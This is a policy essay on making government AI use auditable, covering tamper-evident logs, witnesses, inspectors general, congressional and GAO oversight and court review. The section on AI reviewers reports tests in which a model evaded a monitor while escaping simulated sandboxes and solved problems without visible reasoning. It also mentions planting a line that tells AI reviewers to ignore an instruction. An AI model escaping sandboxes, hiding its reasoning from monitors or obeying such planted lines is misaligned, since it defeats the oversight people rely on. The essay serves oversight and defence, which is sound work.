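The log should then add a linked entry for each action the agent takes, with enough detail to show its effect. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a draft internet standard for AI agents requires a log to record the requested action, but not details such as the recipient of an email. A log that met only this minimum could show that the agent searched the tax database without showing whose records it pulled.

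### Chaining the entries

SHA-256, a common hash function, reduces a text of any length to a 32-byte hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If an administrator changes an official's name in entry 500, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501.

The administrator can hide the change by recalculating every hash from entry 501 to the end, which a computer can do in seconds. A keyed chain makes this harder by mixing a secret key into every hash. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 500 attacks on short keyed logs, including edits, deletions, reordering and forged hashes. The software detected all of them. But the attackers in these tests didn't have the key, and an agency's own administrator might.

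In an older refinement by Schneier and Kelsey, the logging computer regularly replaces its key and erases the old one. Someone who takes over the computer at noon then can't rewrite the morning's entries unless they kept a copy of an earlier key.

Checking a chain also does not reveal whether someone has cut off its end. As *BioFirewall* (2026) explains, the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so an administrator could delete the last 40 entries and the rest would still pass every check. To detect the deletion, an outsider needs to know the latest hash and the number of entries from before it happened.

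### A million entries and 20 hashes

An outsider can check an old entry against the latest hash in a chain, but this takes data from every later entry. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. The software hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash, the root, remains. For entries A, B, C and D, it combines the hashes of A and B, and those of C and D, then combines the two results. To prove that C is in the log, the agency supplies C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. Anyone can then recalculate the root and check that it matches.

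A log with 1,048,576 entries needs 20 rounds of pairing, because 1,048,576 is 2 to the 20th power. To check whether the log contains the official's instruction, a judge needs the entry and 20 hashes, one for each round. At 32 bytes each, the hashes take up 640 bytes. The judge doesn't see any of the other entries.

The proof grows very slowly as the log gets longer. If the whole government logged 17 billion instructions a year, each proof would need at most 34 hashes, or 1,088 bytes.

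### Giving the root to witnesses

The root is useful only if someone outside the agency has a copy. At regular intervals the agency should sign the current root, the number of entries and the time, and send them to several witnesses, such as a court, the National Archives and a university. Witnesses need no security clearance because they receive only hashes.

Each time, a witness also checks that the new log contains the old one unchanged. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives an example in which a log grows from four entries to seven. The witness already holds the root of the first four. The agency sends one hash covering the three new entries, and the witness combines it with the old root. If the result doesn't match the new root, someone has changed the history. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, this check takes at most 21 hashes.

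| What someone does on Friday | How witnesses can tell |
|---|---|
| Changes the official's name in Monday's entry | The entry no longer leads to Monday's root |
| Deletes Monday's entry | The new log doesn't contain the old one unchanged |
| Adds an approval dated Monday | Monday's root doesn't cover the approval |
| Shows a court one log and the National Archives another | The two bodies compare roots and find that they differ |

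The interval between roots limits how precisely witnesses can detect backdating. If the agency sends a root once a day, someone could approve an action at 5 p.m. and date the approval 9 a.m. For high-stakes actions, sending one every minute would be safer.

One honest witness is enough to expose a change. If the other witnesses gave in to pressure and discarded their copies, the remaining copy would still carry the agency's signature, so the agency couldn't easily disown it. At least one witness should therefore be outside the executive branch. The witnesses also have to compare roots, or the agency could give each one a different version of the log. Comparing roots is difficult for millions of web browsers, but a handful of known institutions can do it automatically.

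### The public log of website certificates

The largest working precedent is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for web certificates, built on Merkle trees. When a browser opens a bank's website, it relies on a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's identity. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and obtained fraudulent certificates, including some that attackers used to intercept Gmail users' traffic in Iran. Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency in response. It now protects billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026).

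A certificate authority submits each certificate to a log and gets a signed receipt. Major browsers reject certificates without these receipts, so an authority that skips the logs can hardly sell its certificates. This probably gives the logs much better coverage than a legal duty alone would.

In 2015 Google found in the logs that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec said it had issued 23 test certificates improperly, but Google soon found more in the logs. Chrome later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates altogether.

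The alarm in that case didn't come from the logs. Laurie and colleagues stress that domain owners and other interested parties have to check the logs for bad certificates. In September 2025 Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, acknowledged that a Croatian certificate authority had issued 12 unauthorized certificates for Cloudflare's IP address 1.1.1.1. The certificates, the earliest from February 2024, were in the public logs, but Cloudflare's own monitoring had missed them.

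Monitors would be harder to find for a secret government log. Google could search a public log for its own name, but the protest organizers aren't allowed to read a secret one, so someone with clearance must have the job of searching it for them.

### Publishing the hash and keeping the secret

An agency can publish proof of a secret entry years before it publishes the entry. It would work as follows:

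1. The software adds a long random number to the entry, hashes both together and puts the hash into the tree.
2. The agency encrypts the entry and publishes only the root.
3. A reviewer with clearance opens the entry and checks it against the root.
4. When the agency declassifies the entry, it releases the text, the random number and the hashes that lead to the root. Anyone can then check that the agency hasn't changed the text.

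A proof for one entry includes the hash of its neighbor, and the random number prevents someone from working out the neighbor's contents by hashing thousands of likely instructions until one matches. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another proposed system, similarly encrypts entries by default and lets the operator disclose them individually. If the software hashes each field of an entry separately, the agency can also withhold an informant's name and still prove that the rest is genuine.

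Even if the log contains only hashes, a foreign government could infer from a sudden rise in entries at 3 a.m. that an operation has begun. The agency can avoid this by publishing on a fixed schedule and adding dummy entries that cleared reviewers can recognize.

A hash can't be used to recover deleted text, so if the agency destroys the entry or the only key that decrypts it, witnesses can prove that something is missing but not what it was. Another body should therefore hold an encrypted copy, and several people should hold shares of the key, as in a threshold signature.

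### Instructions that never enter the log

The most serious limit is that a log can't show an instruction that nobody entered in it. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao gives the example of an agent whose signed log passes every mathematical check but lists only three emails, while the mail server shows that the same account had sent four.

Zhao also proves that better signatures can't solve this. An auditor could have exactly the same records whether every instruction that month had the required approvals or an official gave one more without approval and kept it out of the log. In that case, no method of examining the records can establish that every instruction had approval, so the auditor needs a record from someone the agency doesn't control.

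Proving that an agency broke a rule takes less evidence than proving it never did. If an agency claims it always gets approval to search a tax database, a single search in the database's own records without a matching approval disproves the claim, provided the record of approvals is complete.

An experiment in *Hearsay* (2026) compared these two kinds of record. According to Zhao, the researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a separate log of the traffic between the agent and the outside world flagged all 28.

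*HANSARD* (2026) proposes recording at five points that an agent can't avoid if it is to act: when it calls the model, uses a tool, messages another agent, writes to memory or delegates a task. The entries at each point are numbered, so deleting one leaves a gap. But the log covers only the channels that pass through those points.

Government systems could refuse unlogged instructions, as browsers refuse unlogged certificates. The model would run only after the log had returned a signed receipt, and the tax database would open only for a request with a matching receipt. The database has to check too, because an official might have a second copy of the model that runs without receipts. The log should also store the entry before it issues the receipt. A certificate log may issue the receipt first and add the certificate later, but an AI agent can do a lot of damage before the entry is added.

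Refusing unlogged instructions still won't show who gave an order to an aide over Signal or in person.

### False reasons and dishonest loggers

An entry can be authentic and still contain a lie. The official could type "fraud detection" as the purpose of the list, and the log would preserve those words exactly. *Hearsay* makes the same point about agents, whose entries show what they said rather than whether it was true. Similarly, an approval doesn't show what the approver understood.

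As with a written waiver, a false reason in the log is still useful evidence because investigators can compare it with the results. Without the log, the official could choose an explanation after seeing the evidence.

Whoever controls the logging software has more power than someone who lies in an entry, because they could set the software to skip everything from one user account. The Merkle tree would grow normally without those entries. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) acknowledges that if an organization runs its own append-only log, outsiders still have to trust the organization. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, treats logging systems as critical partly because attackers who control them can "corrupt evidence," according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*.

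A separate office should therefore run the logging software, and remote attestation could show outsiders that the approved version is running. Zhao's main recommendation is a second writer, an independent system that records the same actions. For the protest list, this could be the tax agency's database. If the database shows 4,000 lookups by the agent in one day and the agent's log shows 3,100, someone has to account for the other 900. The official doesn't control the tax agency, but the president does, so the second writer for White House orders should preferably be outside the executive branch.

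### AI systems as reviewers

Reading a year's log of 17 billion instructions, at ten seconds each, would take about 24,000 people working full time. AI reviewers could read the whole log and pass a small share of the instructions to people for review.

They would be most reliable at checking instructions and actions, because the agent's written reasoning is becoming less informative. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

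In one of the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models could only do this with problems that would take the student up to about six minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable, though it calls its measures imperfect.

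Monitoring actions can also fail. In another of the institute's tests, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments for running software, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model was a pre-release version without its safety protections, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

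These results cast more doubt on the log's ability to catch a disloyal model than on its ability to catch a corrupt official. An official has to give orders in words the agent understands, and the log records the agent's searches no matter how it reasons. But an official who wants to hide something could give a vague order, such as "prevent unrest before Friday," and let the agent decide whom to target. If the agent doesn't write out its reasoning, the log will contain the order and a list of names, with nothing to connect them.

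AI reviewers also make mistakes. *Hearsay* found that giving examiners the outside log to read didn't improve their answers, so it compared the two logs with fixed rules instead. Ordinary software should do that matching, leaving AI to judge whether an instruction fits its stated purpose. An official could also add a line to an instruction telling AI reviewers to ignore that instruction. To measure how often such tricks work, the agency's overseers should plant fake abuses in the log and count how many the reviewers catch.

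CISA's guidance treats AI output as derived data rather than an authoritative record. It also says people should review actions with serious legal or privacy consequences. A flag from an AI reviewer should therefore start an investigation, and investigators should rely on the original log entry as evidence.

### Log duties in Europe and the United States

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the main American rule on computer logs requires a log like this. Article 12 of the act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events." The American rule, OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), is a memorandum of 22 May about defending federal networks against hackers.

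| | EU AI Act | OMB memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk AI systems, public and private | Most civilian agencies' computer systems |
| Minimum retention | Six months, unless other law provides otherwise | Six months searchable and 12 months retrievable |
| Protection against tampering | Article 12 sets no specific method | Regular hashing at the third of four maturity levels |
| Timing | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | In stages from late 2026 to mid-2027 |

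The AI Act's logging rules are most specific for remote biometric identification. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't require the log to name the official who ordered the search or give the reason. Investigators might therefore be able to identify the two officers who verified a match to a protester's face, but not the official who ordered the search.

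The OMB memorandum also leaves out most of what such an investigation needs. Agencies must log which user account performed an operation, which data someone viewed, changed or destroyed, and any change in access rights. These logs could show that an official's agent opened the tax database, but the list of required logs doesn't mention instructions to AI systems. Twelve months of logs may be enough to investigate a break-in, but that is much shorter than a presidential term. The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems or to certain other systems that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies use.

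In relaxing the previous rules, OMB said that storing vast amounts of data without a clear use was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the August 2023 deadline under the old memorandum, *M-21-31*. But that memorandum included protecting and validating log information in its basic tier, while the new one requires only that logs be "stored" at its first level and doesn't require regular hashing until the third.

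OMB also withdrew the old memorandum before CISA had written the detailed guidance for the new one. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, told CyberScoop (*White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging*) that this gave agencies a reason not to budget for logging for six months or more. CISA published the guidance on 20 August, according to *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026), so agencies have until 18 December 2026 to reach the first level and until about 6 July 2027 to reach the third.

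The memorandum requires logs to be "regularly hashed for veracity" but does not specify who should keep the hashes. An agency could store them next to the log, where the same administrator could change both. OMB could fix this by requiring agencies to send each hash to a body outside their control.

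## Inspectors general and Congress as readers of AI records

A hash can prove that nobody has altered a log, but someone has to read the log to find out whether an official told an AI agent to list protest organizers. In the United States, the natural readers are Congress and inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs. Both already have broad rights to see agency records, but those rights are hard to enforce against a president or department head who resists.

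### What an inspector general can demand

Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978, after Watergate and other scandals. A former inspector general told Lawfare that there are now about 74 statutory inspector general offices, covering nearly the entire executive branch.

The act gives an inspector general timely access to all records and "other materials" available to the agency that relate to its work. Under the National Archives' guidance, an AI audit trail that nobody has used isn't a federal record, but it is still material available to the agency, so an inspector general can demand it if the agency hasn't already deleted it.

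Inspectors general can subpoena documents from people and companies outside the federal government, including AI vendors, and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. They can't subpoena their own agency, so if officials there refuse a request, the inspector general can only complain to the agency head and Congress. In 2015, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the department could withhold some wiretap, grand jury and credit information from its own inspector general. Congress had to pass a law the next year to reverse that.

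An inspector general can't cancel an instruction or punish the person who gave it. The office reports to Congress twice a year. If it finds a particularly serious or flagrant problem, it must immediately report the problem to the agency head, who has seven days to send the report to Congress.

### Stopping an inquiry on security grounds

Several officials, including the attorney general, the director of the CIA and the secretaries of defense, the Treasury and homeland security, can halt an inspector general's work in order to protect secrets. The homeland security provision, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 5, §417*, puts the inspector general under the secretary's "authority, direction, and control" in any audit, investigation or subpoena that requires sensitive information about subjects including counterterrorism, undercover operations and ongoing criminal investigations. An official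 could probably put an inquiry into the list under the secretary's authority by calling the protest organizers terrorism suspects.

A secretary who uses the power must give written reasons, which go to Congress. But a threat to use it may work just as well without Congress being notified. In early 2026 Senator Tammy Duckworth complained that the general counsel of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had sent the inspector general's staff an unprompted reminder that the power exists. She said no secretary had ever used it, and she suspected the reminder was why the office had not opened inquiries she had requested into immigration agents' use of force.

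### Access on request and standing access

The DHS inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, was also having trouble getting data. His office told Congress in a letter on 2 March 2026 that on 3 April 2025 it had requested access to a counterintelligence database for a criminal investigation. The department proposed conditions that would have made the office reveal details of the investigation, so the office refused them. The advocacy group Public Citizen lists other databases to which DHS had revoked or denied the office's access, including the main immigration enforcement database. An investigator would need that database to check how an AI agent had used immigration records against the organizers.

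Kristi Noem, who was then the secretary, denied blocking investigations and criticized Cuffari for wanting "unfettered access" to everything in the department.

Eleven months passed between Cuffari's request and the letter. If the database had been an AI log that the agency kept for only six months, every entry from the day of the request would have been deleted by then. A request also reveals what the inspector general is investigating, which gives a guilty official time to prepare an explanation.

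Standing access would avoid both problems. The log would send each entry to the inspector general's own computers as the agency created it, and investigators could search it without asking anyone. They could also look for abuse that nobody had reported, whereas with access on request they need some reason to suspect the official before they know what to ask for.

Noem's objection has some merit, though. A second copy gives foreign spies another target, and an inspector general can misuse it. According to *The Nuts and Bolts of Enforcing AI Guardrails*, a 2024 Just Security article, the inspector general's offices at the National Security Agency and the Social Security Administration had retaliated against whistleblowers. An office like that could use the AI log to look for more whistleblowers. The system should therefore log the inspector general's searches too, and investigators should need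 an outsider's approval to search for a named employee who isn't under investigation.

### What a random sample can find

If one instruction in 1,000 is improper and an inspector general reads a random sample of 1,000, the sample will contain one improper instruction on average, but it may contain none. Each instruction has a 0.999 chance of being proper, so the chance that all 1,000 are proper is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The inspector general therefore has about a 63% chance of finding at least one improper instruction.

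| Share of instructions that are improper | Chance that a sample of 1,000 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | More than 99.9% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | About 3 million |

This assumes that readers recognize every improper instruction they see. If they recognize only half, the 63% drops to 39%. Even an inspector general who finds nothing improper in 1,000 instructions can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about three in 1,000. At an agency that gives its AI systems 10 million instructions a year, up to about 30,000 could still be improper.

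Random samples are good for measuring common problems, such as staff who paste taxpayers' details into the wrong system. An order to list protest organizers might be one of ten abuses in 10 million instructions, and a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly miss all ten. To find it, investigators need to search for particular features, such as every instruction that led an agent to combine two agencies' records about named people. If the search returned 20,000 instructions, one investigator could read them all in about four months, at two minutes each.

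The filters should check what the agent did, because an official can disguise the purpose of an instruction more easily than hide a search of the tax database. The inspector general should keep the filters secret from the agency, and should also draw and read a random sample of entries, which may reveal kinds of abuse that the filters weren't designed to catch. If the agency drew the sample, it could leave out the worst entries.

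### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. They learned of it in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. The law allows a president to dismiss an inspector general but requires 30 days' notice to Congress and a substantive reason for each case, neither of which Trump gave.

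Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. On 24 September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had violated the Inspector General Act, The Washington Times (2025) reported. But she refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that such an order requires irreparable harm, which losing 30 days in office isn't, and that Trump could give proper notice and dismiss them again a month later.

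Reyes postponed the remaining issues until the Supreme Court had decided another case about the president's power to dismiss officials. In June 2026 the court ruled that the president can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). That ruling may not settle whether Congress can require notice and reasons, which is all the Inspector General Act requires. In July Reyes told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. There was no final decision by late that month. Even if the inspectors general win, they may get only back pay.

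### The offices since

Trump has since secured Senate confirmation for eight inspectors general, including those for the Pentagon, the CIA and the intelligence community. Government Executive (2026) reports that most of those confirmed had worked in one of his administrations, though the latest nominees generally have experience in an inspector general's office. One new inspector general, a former Republican congressman, spent weeks praising Trump and attacking California's Democratic governor, according to *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission* (2026).

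*Under Trump, government watchdogs losing their independence* (2026) reports that inspector general offices also lost 16.6% of their staff between January 2025 and early 2026, a bigger cut than in the government overall. The watchdog group CREW counted more than 55% of the presidentially appointed inspector general posts as vacant (*By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*). Vacancies were a smaller problem before Trump's second term. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found ten of these posts empty in September 2017.

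*Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, an essay in Executive Functions, a newsletter about presidential power, argues that the vacancies may be better than the alternative. Under a 2022 law, the inspector general's deputy normally fills an empty post. The president can choose someone else, but only a senior official who already works in an inspector general's office and was there for more than 90 days before the vacancy. The administration has mostly complied, so career staff run most of the offices.

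These offices have a mixed record in what they investigate. The new Pentagon inspector general, Platte Moring, froze a staff proposal to review targeting in strikes on boats suspected of smuggling drugs, because he wanted to consult the department's leaders first and thought the review could become "highly political." But in May 2026 his office reported that the Pentagon no longer had the staff and capabilities to meet its legal duties to protect civilians in war, according to a letter from two Democratic members of Congress (Crow and Warren, 2026).

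Other inspectors general have investigated cabinet members. Cuffari looked into a $220 million advertising campaign at DHS, and Trump later fired Noem over it. The Labor Department's inspector general, a former Republican congressman, pursued allegations of travel fraud and other misconduct by the labor secretary. Before Moring took over, an acting inspector general at the Pentagon completed a critical report on Defense Secretary Hegseth's use of Signal. Executive Functions attributes the report's completion partly to a request from the leaders of both parties on the Senate Armed Services Committee.

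An inspector general in 2026 would therefore probably investigate a mid-level official, and perhaps a cabinet secretary, who misused government AI. If the White House wanted the list of organizers, an investigation would be much less likely without strong support from Congress.

### Designing for a captured watchdog

A log that only the agency and its inspector general hold is unsafe if the president can replace both. A third body should keep an encrypted copy, and it could split the decryption key among the inspector general, GAO and a court so that any two of them could open the log. If the president appointed an ally as inspector general, GAO and the court could still read it. GAO, which works for Congress, couldn't open the log alone, so Congress couldn't use it to browse executive secrets. That may make the arrangement easier for the executive to accept.

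Software should also notify Congress automatically when someone interferes with oversight. When the agencies locked out their inspectors general in January 2025, such software could have reported it within minutes. It could also report that a department head had stopped an inquiry or that an AI system had stopped sending entries to its log. The notices need not contain secrets. They should go to the committee leaders of both parties, because a chair from the president's party may prefer to ignore them. The software should also send a short message every day, even if nothing has happened, so that a missing message would show that someone had switched the notices off.

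Fixed terms are a more popular idea, but a weaker one. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, but Trump dismissed James Comey less than four years into it. After the Supreme Court's June ruling, judges are probably even less likely to enforce a term against the president. The 2022 law has worked better because it leaves the president free to dismiss an inspector general but limits who can take over. Congress could go further by banning anyone who was a political appointee in the previous five years from serving as acting inspector general. Confirmed appointees are harder to restrict by statute, since the Senate can always approve a loyalist.

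Officials can also control inspectors general through funding. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a think tank, reports that the administration defunded operations that support their work. Reading AI logs takes staff and computers, so Congress should fund it through a separate budget line that the agency can't redirect.

### Requests and subpoenas from Congress

Congressional committees usually start with a letter, and an agency can ignore all or part of it without penalty. If the committee's majority is determined to get the log, it can issue a subpoena, which legally obliges the agency to hand it over.

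A congressional subpoena is difficult to enforce. The House or Senate can hold an official in contempt and refer the case for prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it doesn't do so when an official withholds information on the president's orders. Either chamber could in theory arrest the official itself, but neither has done so since the 1930s. The remaining option is usually a civil lawsuit.

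In April 2019 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel. He testified more than two years later, in June 2021, after Trump had left office. In 2011 a House committee subpoenaed Justice Department documents about Operation Fast and Furious, a failed gun-trafficking investigation. A judge ordered the department to produce many of them in 2016, and the two sides settled in 2019.

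House subpoenas expire at the end of each two-year Congress. The next House can reissue them, but an official who delays long enough may never have to comply. Delay is a bigger problem with AI logs because the rules may let an agency delete them after a year. A committee should therefore demand in its first letter that the agency preserve the logs, and Congress should make it illegal to delete any log entry that a committee has requested, even while the request is in dispute.

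A subpoena to the AI vendor may be quicker than one to the White House, because the company has less reason to fight it. But the vendor may not have the log, especially if its contract forbids it to keep data or the model runs on a classified network.

### What the intelligence committees learn

The National Security Act requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, even if they don't ask, and to report illegal ones promptly. An intelligence office at DHS that used AI to compile the list of organizers would probably have to tell the committees, but an ordinary enforcement office that did so would have no such duty.

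The duty is also vague about how much detail an agency must report. An agency could tell the committees that it uses AI to analyze threats and never show them an instruction. It could argue that one instruction among thousands is too minor to report.

In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit a briefing on covert action (secret operations to influence events abroad) to eight people: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and on each of the two intelligence committees. Secrecy is a fair reason for small briefings, but the lawmakers who attend generally can't consult their staff. After a restricted briefing on a secret surveillance program in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller told Vice President Cheney in a handwritten letter that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not properly evaluate what he had heard. He kept a sealed copy of the letter but could do little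 else.

An AI system is at least as hard to evaluate from a briefing. The eight leaders would hear officials describe what the system does, but they would need the system prompt and the log to check that description. At least one cleared technical expert who works for Congress should therefore attend and be able to examine the log. Forethought suggests bringing more technical experts into Congress through fellowships and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised lawmakers on science until Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

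### Auditors the president can't dismiss

GAO is in some ways a better reader of AI logs than an inspector general. It belongs to Congress. The president nominates its head, the comptroller general, for a 15-year term but can't dismiss them. GAO can examine the records of most agencies and sue if they refuse. It can also compare agencies, which would help if an official had split the work on the organizers between the tax and immigration departments.

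GAO's powers are weakest over intelligence and other highly sensitive records. It cannot sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The president or the director of OMB can also block a lawsuit over certain other sensitive records by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair government operations. The intelligence agencies cooperate with some GAO audits but have long resisted audits of their core work. Forethought wants GAO to have more auditors, but they would therefore help little without a right to see the logs.

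Congress could give GAO a narrow right of access to AI records. Its auditors could see who gave and approved each instruction, what kind of data the system used and how many Americans it affected, but they might not see the names of informants or the content of intercepted messages. This access would be enough for them to notice, for example, that an intelligence office had searched for 400 people who all belonged to one political movement. The auditors could then take the matter to the intelligence committees, whose members can see the rest.

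GAO audits would be useful for checking whether agencies keep complete logs and whether inspectors general read them. They would seldom stop an abuse in progress, even if GAO had better access, because they often take a year or more.

### Whistleblowers

Many abuses come to light because someone who saw them told an outsider. Most civilian federal employees can report wrongdoing to an inspector general or to Congress, and the law protects them from retaliation. Intelligence agency employees have a narrower route. They normally take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees.

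In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence didn't forward it to Congress by the deadline, and the Justice Department advised that the law didn't require him to. Congress received it in late September, only after Atkinson had told the committees that it existed. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

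When an AI agent compiles a list of organizers, the only potential whistleblower may be a system administrator. Congress should therefore explicitly protect the people who run AI systems and read their logs, and let them take complaints directly to the intelligence committees rather than through the agency head.

A numbered log could also make reporting safer. A whistleblower could give a committee the serial number of a suspicious entry without copying any classified text. The committee would know which entry to ask for, and the agency could not easily deny that it existed.

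### Executive privilege

A president who doesn't want Congress to see a log can also claim executive privilege, the power to keep some communications confidential. The privilege is strongest for discussions between the president and close White House advisers, but in 1974 the Supreme Court still ordered President Nixon to hand over tapes of such discussions for a criminal trial. A weaker privilege covers advice and drafts inside agencies before they make a decision.

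Both privileges exist to protect frank advice. That purpose supports covering an official's questions to an AI model, but it does not support covering an order to open enforcement files on the organizers.

The hardest case is a president who asks an AI adviser how to deal with a protest movement and then tells it to carry out its advice. Courts haven't settled whether a conversation with an AI gets the same protection from disclosure as one with an aide. If the log stores advice and actions separately, Congress could at least get the record of actions while the dispute over the conversation continues.

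Courts prefer that Congress and the White House settle such disputes themselves, and a well-built log would give them more ways to do so. The White House could let a few members of Congress read an entry without taking copies, or provide counts and dates but withhold the text. Congress could use the published hashes to check that the White House hadn't altered what it showed.

### What lawmakers don't know about AI targeting

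The war with Iran has shown how little Congress can learn about government AI through the usual channels. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, published shortly after the strikes began, reported that the leaders of both parties on the House Armed Services Committee acknowledged they had no clear picture of how AI was being used. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat, planned to push for classified briefings to learn more. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair, didn't have enough detail to know whether a person always approved a strike. "I'm not looking for detail like that," he said, explaining that he already had too much to do.

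Rob Wittman, another Republican on the committee, was confident that a human always makes the decision. He may be right, but Wilbanks and Chappell note that the Pentagon reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. To check this, Congress would need to know how many people reviewed those targets, for how long, and how often they rejected one.

The public learned some of what it knows by accident. In June 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief disclosed, in a sworn statement for a lawsuit against xAI, that a government version of Grok had contributed to strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. By July the Pentagon had not published a completed investigation of the strike on a girls' school in Minab, which killed more than 170 people, according to local authorities. Nobody has publicly blamed an AI error for the strike, but without the records outsiders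 can't rule one out.

In early November, eight months after the strikes began, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) set out in *Questions for Congress* what lawmakers should ask defense officials about the use of AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Officials can answer such questions in general terms, for example by saying that humans remain in control, and lawmakers have little to check the answer against.

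A targeting system's log could show which model suggested a target, what data it relied on, who approved the strike and how many seconds passed between the suggestion and the approval. But Wilbanks and Chappell find that the Senate's military AI bills give little guidance on what records the Pentagon must keep to reconstruct a decision. Gillibrand's bill would require audit mechanisms for high-consequence AI, though it would also let the Pentagon delay telling Congress about some capabilities when immediate disclosure could endanger national security.

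### After the midterms

Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, and the new Congress meets in January. Before the vote, Forethought predicted that Congress would have more reason to oversee the executive if the president's opponents controlled it. Rogers's remark suggests why. A chair from the president's party gains little from finding a scandal and may lose the president's support, while an opposition chair can gain a great deal. An opposition chair can also issue subpoenas, which a senior member of the minority such as Smith cannot do, and the opposition needs a majority in only one chamber to have that power.

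The new incentive has limits. Lawmakers looking for a scandal will probably focus more on events that make news, such as the strike on the school, than on whether agencies keep their AI logs long enough. Partisan demands may also help inspectors general less than the joint request that led to the Signal report did. If the administration resists a subpoena for as long as McGahn did, the case could outlast the new Congress.

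The incentive will also weaken whenever one party again controls both Congress and the White House, which could happen as early as 2029. Opposition lawmakers should therefore spend some of the next two years on permanent rules, such as standing access for inspectors general and automatic notices to both parties. Trump could veto these rules as a separate bill, but he would find it harder to reject the annual defense bill over a few paragraphs about logs. Some Republicans might also support the rules, since the next president could be a Democrat.

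## Court review of AI-assisted decisions and access to AI records

A judge has to rule on any lawsuit that meets the legal requirements, whichever party controls Congress, whereas a committee chair can decide not to ask about an AI system. Plaintiffs may also get to read the prompts officials wrote, as they did in a 2026 case about two political appointees who had used ChatGPT to help end more than 1,400 humanities grants.

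### Suing under the Administrative Procedure Act

Courts review most federal agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. The person suing must have standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury that the agency caused and a court can remedy. A scholar who loses a $60,000 grant qualifies, but someone who merely dislikes how an agency uses AI does not.

The agency's action must also be final, meaning that it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A letter ending a grant is final, but an AI system's ranking of grants isn't if an official still has to choose among them. Opening an enforcement file on someone normally isn't final either, so the protest organizers might have to wait for a fine or a tax bill before they could sue. In 1980 the Supreme Court refused to let an oil company challenge even a formal complaint from the Federal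 Trade Commission before the commission had decided the case.

If an AI agent denies a benefit and nobody at the agency reviews the denial, the agency has nothing left to decide, so the denial is probably final. Removing people from the process may therefore make an agency's AI easier to challenge in court.

The court then asks whether the decision was lawful, and whether the agency examined the relevant data and gave a satisfactory reason for its choice. Judges consider only the reason the agency gave at the time, so the agency can't invent a better one for the trial. If an official asks a model today why it flagged a grant last year, the answer is a new explanation and shouldn't count.

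### Prompts, outputs and settings in the record

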